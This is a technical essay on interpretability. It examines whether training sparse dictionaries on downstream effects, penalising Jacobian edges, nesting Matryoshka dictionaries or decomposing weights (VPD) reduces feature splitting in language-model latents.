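Ablation measures a latent's effects after the dictionary has been trained, but researchers can also train the dictionary on those effects and see whether latents still split. A separate comma latent helps an ordinary SAE reconstruct activations whenever those on commas differ from those on other punctuation marks, even if no later layer uses the difference. If the loss depends only on downstream effects, a comma latent helps only when later layers treat commas differently. Splitting should then persist if the child latents have specialised downstream connections, and decrease if they only repeat their parent's connections.

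In the worked example, the activations on a comma were $0.8p + 0.6u_1$. If later layers read only $p$, one latent that writes $0.8p$ on every punctuation mark is enough, and its activation is 0.8, compared with 1 for a comma latent. If later layers also read the three $u$'s, separate children still require the least total activation.

This argument doesn't cover exact copies. If siblings have the same decoder vector and never fire together, merging them lowers neither the total activation nor the number of active latents. A loss based on downstream effects therefore doesn't reward merging them, and discouraging exact copies requires a different kind of penalty.

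### End-to-end dictionaries

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the output of GPT-2 small. They replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and compared the next-token probabilities $\hat y$ with the original model's probabilities $y$. The loss is

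$$\mathcal{L}_{e2e} = KL(\hat y, y) + \phi\,\|f(a)\|_1,$$

where $KL$ is a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, $f(a)$ is the list of latent activations and $\phi$ sets the price of activity. An SAE could score well on this loss by producing the right output through the wrong intermediate steps. A second version therefore adds the squared error in the activations $a^{(k)}$ of all later layers:

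$$\mathcal{L}_{e2e+ds} = \mathcal{L}_{e2e} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|^2.$$

Here $l$ is the SAE's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 that each started with 46,080 latents and harm the model's predictions by similar amounts. Its last column uses the cosine between each decoder vector and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. Braun and colleagues treat this cosine as a proxy for splitting, since split latents tend to point in similar directions.

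| Training | Increase in model's loss | Active latents per token | Live latents | Mean nearest-neighbour cosine, relative to ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.145 | 69.4 | 26,000 | – |
| End-to-end | 0.144 | 27.5 | 22,000 | −0.166 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 0.125 | 36.8 | 15,000 | −0.04 |

Both new dictionaries have fewer live latents and more orthogonal decoder vectors, which Braun and colleagues interpret as less splitting. But the mean cosine similarity drops more in the pure end-to-end SAEs, which are less trustworthy because they reproduce the later layers' activations poorly and learn quite different latents when trained from different random seeds. In the version that also matches the later layers, which is consistent across seeds, the mean drops by only 0.04.

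The proxy is also doubtful. Within each type of SAE, the dictionaries with fewer live latents had more similar neighbours, whereas we'd expect the opposite if the similarity came mainly from splitting. Braun and colleagues suggest that the similarity may depend more on sparsity or on how well the SAE preserves the model's output.

They also mapped the decoder vectors in two dimensions and looked at regions where one type of dictionary had many more latents than the other. In one region, the ordinary SAE has separate latents for phrases such as "led by", "killed by", "stop by" and "step-by-step", while the latents trained on later layers fire on "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. This fits the idea that many distinctions between contexts of "by" have little effect downstream. In the region for the end-of-document marker, however, the new dictionary has 48 latents and the ordinary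 SAE has two, so a loss based on downstream effects can also increase the number of latents for one token.

A third region is harder to reconcile with the prediction. It contains latents that promote words for starting a new sentence, 67 from the ordinary SAE and three from the new SAE. One of the ordinary SAE's latents fires on full stops and newlines in technical text and promotes "Additionally" and "However". Another fires on full stops in baking recipes and promotes "Then" and "Afterwards". These latents have specialised edges to output tokens, so the new SAE should have kept them. A neighbouring region with similar latents has 19 from the new SAE and eight from the ordinary one, which offsets only part of the difference. The new SAE may also produce the same predictions by combining a general full-stop latent with a latent for recipes.

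The best evidence that ordinary SAEs use latents for differences without downstream effects comes from layer 10. One region of that layer's map has 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and two from the new one. These latents have no obvious common meaning, but they all point partly away from the main direction of variation in the activations. Braun and colleagues replaced the activations along that direction with those from other text, at every position except the first. The output probabilities hardly changed (a KL divergence of 0.01), and doing the same for any of the next 29 directions changed them more. A large component of a decoder vector can therefore have almost no edges, as the algebra showed was possible.

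With all three losses, dictionaries that started larger ended up with more live latents. Edge strengths are also hard to compare across the three types of dictionary because their reconstructions differ in length. At layer 6, the ordinary SAE's reconstructions are on average 92% as long as the original activations, compared with 31% for the pure end-to-end SAE. Later normalisation steps compensate for much of this difference, but raw attributions don't correct for it.

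### Penalising the connections

Another approach is to charge for the edges themselves. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output. They add a penalty on the Jacobian $J$, a table that records how much a small change in each input latent changes each output latent:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \|y-\hat y\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|.$$

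Here $x$ and $y$ are the MLP's input and output. Each SAE keeps only its $k$ strongest latents on a token, so at most $k^2$ entries of $J$ are non-zero. With $k = 32$, that is at most 1,024 non-zero entries, while $J$ could have a billion entries in total.

The penalty greatly reduced the number of substantial connections and made reconstruction slightly worse. It worked much better on trained models than on the same models with randomised weights. Farnik and colleagues take this as a sign that language models learn sparse connections, and that the dictionary doesn't merely impose them.

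Fewer connections per token doesn't necessarily mean less splitting, though. Suppose all decoder vectors have length 1 and the MLP acts roughly linearly, as Farnik and colleagues found it does between their latents. If a parent splits into exact copies that never fire together, each token still has one active copy with the same edges, so the penalty doesn't change. If two parallel latents each fire at half strength, both have a full-sized entry in $J$ and the penalty doubles. The penalty therefore discourages dividing an edge's effect between latents that fire together, but not repeating the edge in latents that fire on different tokens.

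The Jacobian penalty can even encourage splitting. On a comma, a general latent along $p$ and a specific one along $u_1$, each with an edge of 1 to its own target, incur a total penalty of 2. A single comma latent along $0.8p + 0.6u_1$ incurs a penalty of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Like the ordinary sparsity penalty, the Jacobian penalty therefore favours a latent that combines the general and specific parts.

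Repeated edges do increase the training penalty in a sparsely connected CLT, where the connections have to be the same for all inputs. Training learns an on/off mask for the virtual weights and penalizes the number left on. A later latent that depends on whether the text mentions an animal could use a single connection to an "animal" latent. If the dictionary has only "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and so on, the later latent needs a connection to each.

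In an early trial on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, the method's developer found that this penalty did not prevent splitting. In some cases, the dictionary contained narrower latents in place of the direction that the later computation used. The trial is weak evidence about how well the approach could work, since most latents died during training and reconstruction was poor even without the mask.

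The difficulty may be more basic than poor training. Suppose a model represents a thousand animals as combinations of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some later layers look up facts about elephants in particular, while others use only size. Either an elephant latent or a combination of attribute latents can reconstruct the elephant activation, but a dictionary that used both at full strength would produce twice the activation. Sparsity favours the animal latents because only one has to be active. A later latent that depends on size then has up to a thousand edges, one per animal, each proportional to that animal's size. The strengths are specific to each animal, but all the edges come from a single size direction that the dictionary doesn't contain.

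### Keeping the parent beside its children

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to keep the broad direction. As Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe them, they contain a series of nested dictionaries. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first $m_2$, and so on, and the loss adds up the errors:

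$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M}\|x - \hat x_m\|^2.$$

Early latents have to cover many inputs, so they tend to be general. If the punctuation latent stopped firing on commas, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct commas badly, which discourages absorption.

In the worked example, suppose the smallest dictionary has room only for the parent, which writes $0.8p + 0.2(u_1+u_2+u_3)$ on every mark. On a comma, the comma latent then has to add the difference, $0.4u_1 - 0.2u_2 - 0.2u_3$.

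| The target reads | Attribution from parent on a comma | Attribution from comma latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| $u_1$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $u_2$ | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The parent supplies the whole general edge on every mark, and no child has a copy. However, the parent and child now split the comma-specific edge. The comma latent also has a negative edge to the target for full stops, but this edge only cancels the parent's error. An analyst could mistake it for evidence that the model uses commas to suppress a full-stop latent. These predictions come from the algebra, and checking them would require measuring the edges in a trained Matryoshka SAE.

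*Tree SAE* (2026) presents another hierarchical design and defines splitting as learning specialised concepts such as "punctuation mark and comma" without a general punctuation latent. By that definition, keeping the parent latent is enough to prevent splitting. The edges also depend on whether the parent still fires when a child does, and whether the child's decoder vector still contains the general direction.

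Nesting doesn't remove the pressure to split within each group of new latents. Martin-Linares and Ling note that latents in the same nested dictionary can still be redundant or combine several concepts, and can differ between training runs. Jin and colleagues list Matryoshka SAEs as failing to preserve reconstruction, but Martin-Linares and Ling call the reconstruction competitive.

To find a more stable set of general latents, Martin-Linares and Ling score each latent in the smallest dictionary by its effect on the model's next-token loss. The score on one token is

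$$|a_j\; g^{T}\bar d_j|,$$

where $a_j$ is the latent's activation, $\bar d_j$ its decoder direction and $g$ the gradient of the loss at that point in the model. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score, use it as the core of a new Matryoshka SAE, and repeat. After seven rounds on Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents had been in the core for both of the last two selections.

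The small core isn't evidence that few distinctions matter downstream, because the scoring may exclude most narrow children. A latent's overall score is a high percentile of its scores across tokens, such as the 99th. If this includes tokens where the latent is inactive, as the formula implies, then at the 99th percentile any latent that fires on less than 1% of tokens scores zero and can't enter the core. Each round also carries over only the encoder vectors and relearns the decoder vectors from scratch, so the 197 latents are consistent in what they detect, but their outgoing edges could change between rounds.

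### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid activation dictionaries altogether and divide up the model's weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{T}.$$

The vector $V_c$ determines what a part reads and $U_c$ what it writes, much like a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. But a part has no threshold of its own, and together the parts have to reproduce the model's weights. A correction term $\Delta$ contains any remaining difference.

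A separate network estimates how important each part is on each token, from $g = 0$ (unnecessary) to $g = 1$ (indispensable). Training then multiplies every part by a number between its $g$ and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. An unnecessary part can therefore be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1, in any combination with the others. VPD draws some combinations at random and searches for others that change the output as much as possible. A further penalty keeps the number of important parts low.

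This penalizes copies, because only particular combinations of them give the right output. Suppose a matrix contains one mechanism that reads punctuation and writes $p$, and a decomposition replaces it with three full copies, each marked as important on only one kind of mark. On a comma, the other two copies can be anywhere from off to fully on. If both are fully on, the output is $3p$ instead of $p$. The three copies also add up to three times the original mechanism, so $\Delta$ has to contain −2 times the mechanism. VPD treats $\Delta$ as unnecessary too, so with $\Delta$ on and the other two copies off, the output is $-p$.

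Dividing the mechanism into three parts of one-third strength avoids the overshoot, but then all three parts are important on every mark, so the decomposition is penalized for three parts when one would be enough. An ordinary transcoder has neither problem, because its thresholds keep the other siblings inactive and its training doesn't involve switching them on to measure the effect.

VPD allows some repeated edges but rules out copies that all respond to the same input. Suppose the model reads $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ through separate mechanisms and writes $p$ for each. The full-stop and question-mark parts then contribute nothing on a comma, even when fully on, so three parts with identical outputs can coexist. VPD slightly favours them over one combined part, because another penalty rises with how often each part is important.

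Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their main decomposition has 38,912 parts, with about 205 in use per token. To test for splitting, they trained versions with half, one, two and four times this capacity, and counted the parts that activated at least once per million tokens. The count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 at all four capacities. By contrast, the number of live latents in per-layer transcoders and CLTs grew roughly in line with dictionary size, over a range of about 4,000 to 32,000 latents.

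More live latents could reflect new concepts rather than splitting, so they also matched output vectors between dictionaries. Of the latents in the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in the larger one, counting any cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. Only 2.7% of the parts in the smallest VPD decomposition had more than one match in the largest, although capacity again grew eightfold.

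### How much the comparison shows

The gap between 57.0% and 2.7% probably exaggerates the difference, because VPD's parts vary more from one run to the next. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with different random seeds, the parts' output vectors had an average cosine of 0.48 with their best matches in the other run, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. At a cut-off of 0.5, many VPD parts may therefore fail to match even their own counterparts, let alone two children. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the result is qualitatively stable for cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Matching two VPD runs of equal capacity at the same cut-off would show how many matches to expect without splitting.

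The flat count of live parts is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on a cut-off for cosine. Either the model has no further mechanisms for extra parts to represent, or the training fails to use the extra capacity. Some behaviour was left to capture, since scaling each part by its estimated importance raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.99, a level the original model had reached after about 9% of its training. Adding capacity did not noticeably reduce this loss. However, Bushnaq and colleagues say the same pattern appears in toy models whose mechanisms they know, which favours the first explanation.

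The protection against copies is also incomplete. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of unnecessary parts, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so some combinations still ruin the output. Full copies should damage the output even when unnecessary parts are combined at random, but subtler redundancy might not.

In one of Bushnaq and colleagues' case studies, an attention part that fires on forms of "to be" interacts with two parts that fire on earlier words. One fires on "it", and the other on words that often come before such a verb, including "it" and "there". The researchers describe the two interactions as playing mostly overlapping roles. Contributions to an attention score add up, so when the earlier word is "it", the two parts presumably divide one connection between them.

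VPD does have an advantage over transcoders trained end to end. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all the MLPs with transcoders trained on the original model's activations. When the transcoders received those activations as input, the best raised the model's loss by only 0.18. When each transcoder's input included the errors of the earlier ones, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained with those errors failed when given the original activations, because they had learned to compensate for one another. Some edges between their features may therefore correct errors and have no counterpart in the model. VPD raised the loss by about 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition.

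VPD's developers made all these comparisons. They say they have seen the same flat count in every model they have decomposed, but the published comparison with transcoders covers one small language model. Larger models may have many more mechanisms that differ only in context, and nobody has yet shown how VPD would treat them.

### Seven latents or two parts

Even if the model uses one mechanism for many inputs, narrower latents can describe those inputs usefully. In the idealised loop of weekdays, for example, a weight matrix that rotates the loop to find a later day needs only two parts, one for each direction in the loop's plane, but a dictionary can have seven latents, one per day.

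Seven parts, each reading and writing along the direction of its own day, would fail VPD's test. The simplest example is a matrix that copies the plane unchanged. On Monday, the Monday part alone gives the right output. If the Tuesday part is also on, it adds to the output, because the two directions are only about 51 degrees apart. The result is 1.47 times too long and rotated about 19 degrees towards Tuesday. With all seven parts on, the direction is right again, but the output is 3.5 times too long.

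The seven latents nevertheless correspond to real differences between texts, and an analyst can use them to tell which day the model is representing. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* compares such latents to the blind men in the proverb who each touch a different part of an elephant. Each latent gives a correct but incomplete view of a curved structure.

Their edges also differ systematically. In the idealised loop, each day's list of virtual weights is a linear combination of three lists, one shared by all seven days and one for each of the plane's two directions, so a table of seven latents and a thousand targets would contain 7,000 virtual weights but have rank at most 3.
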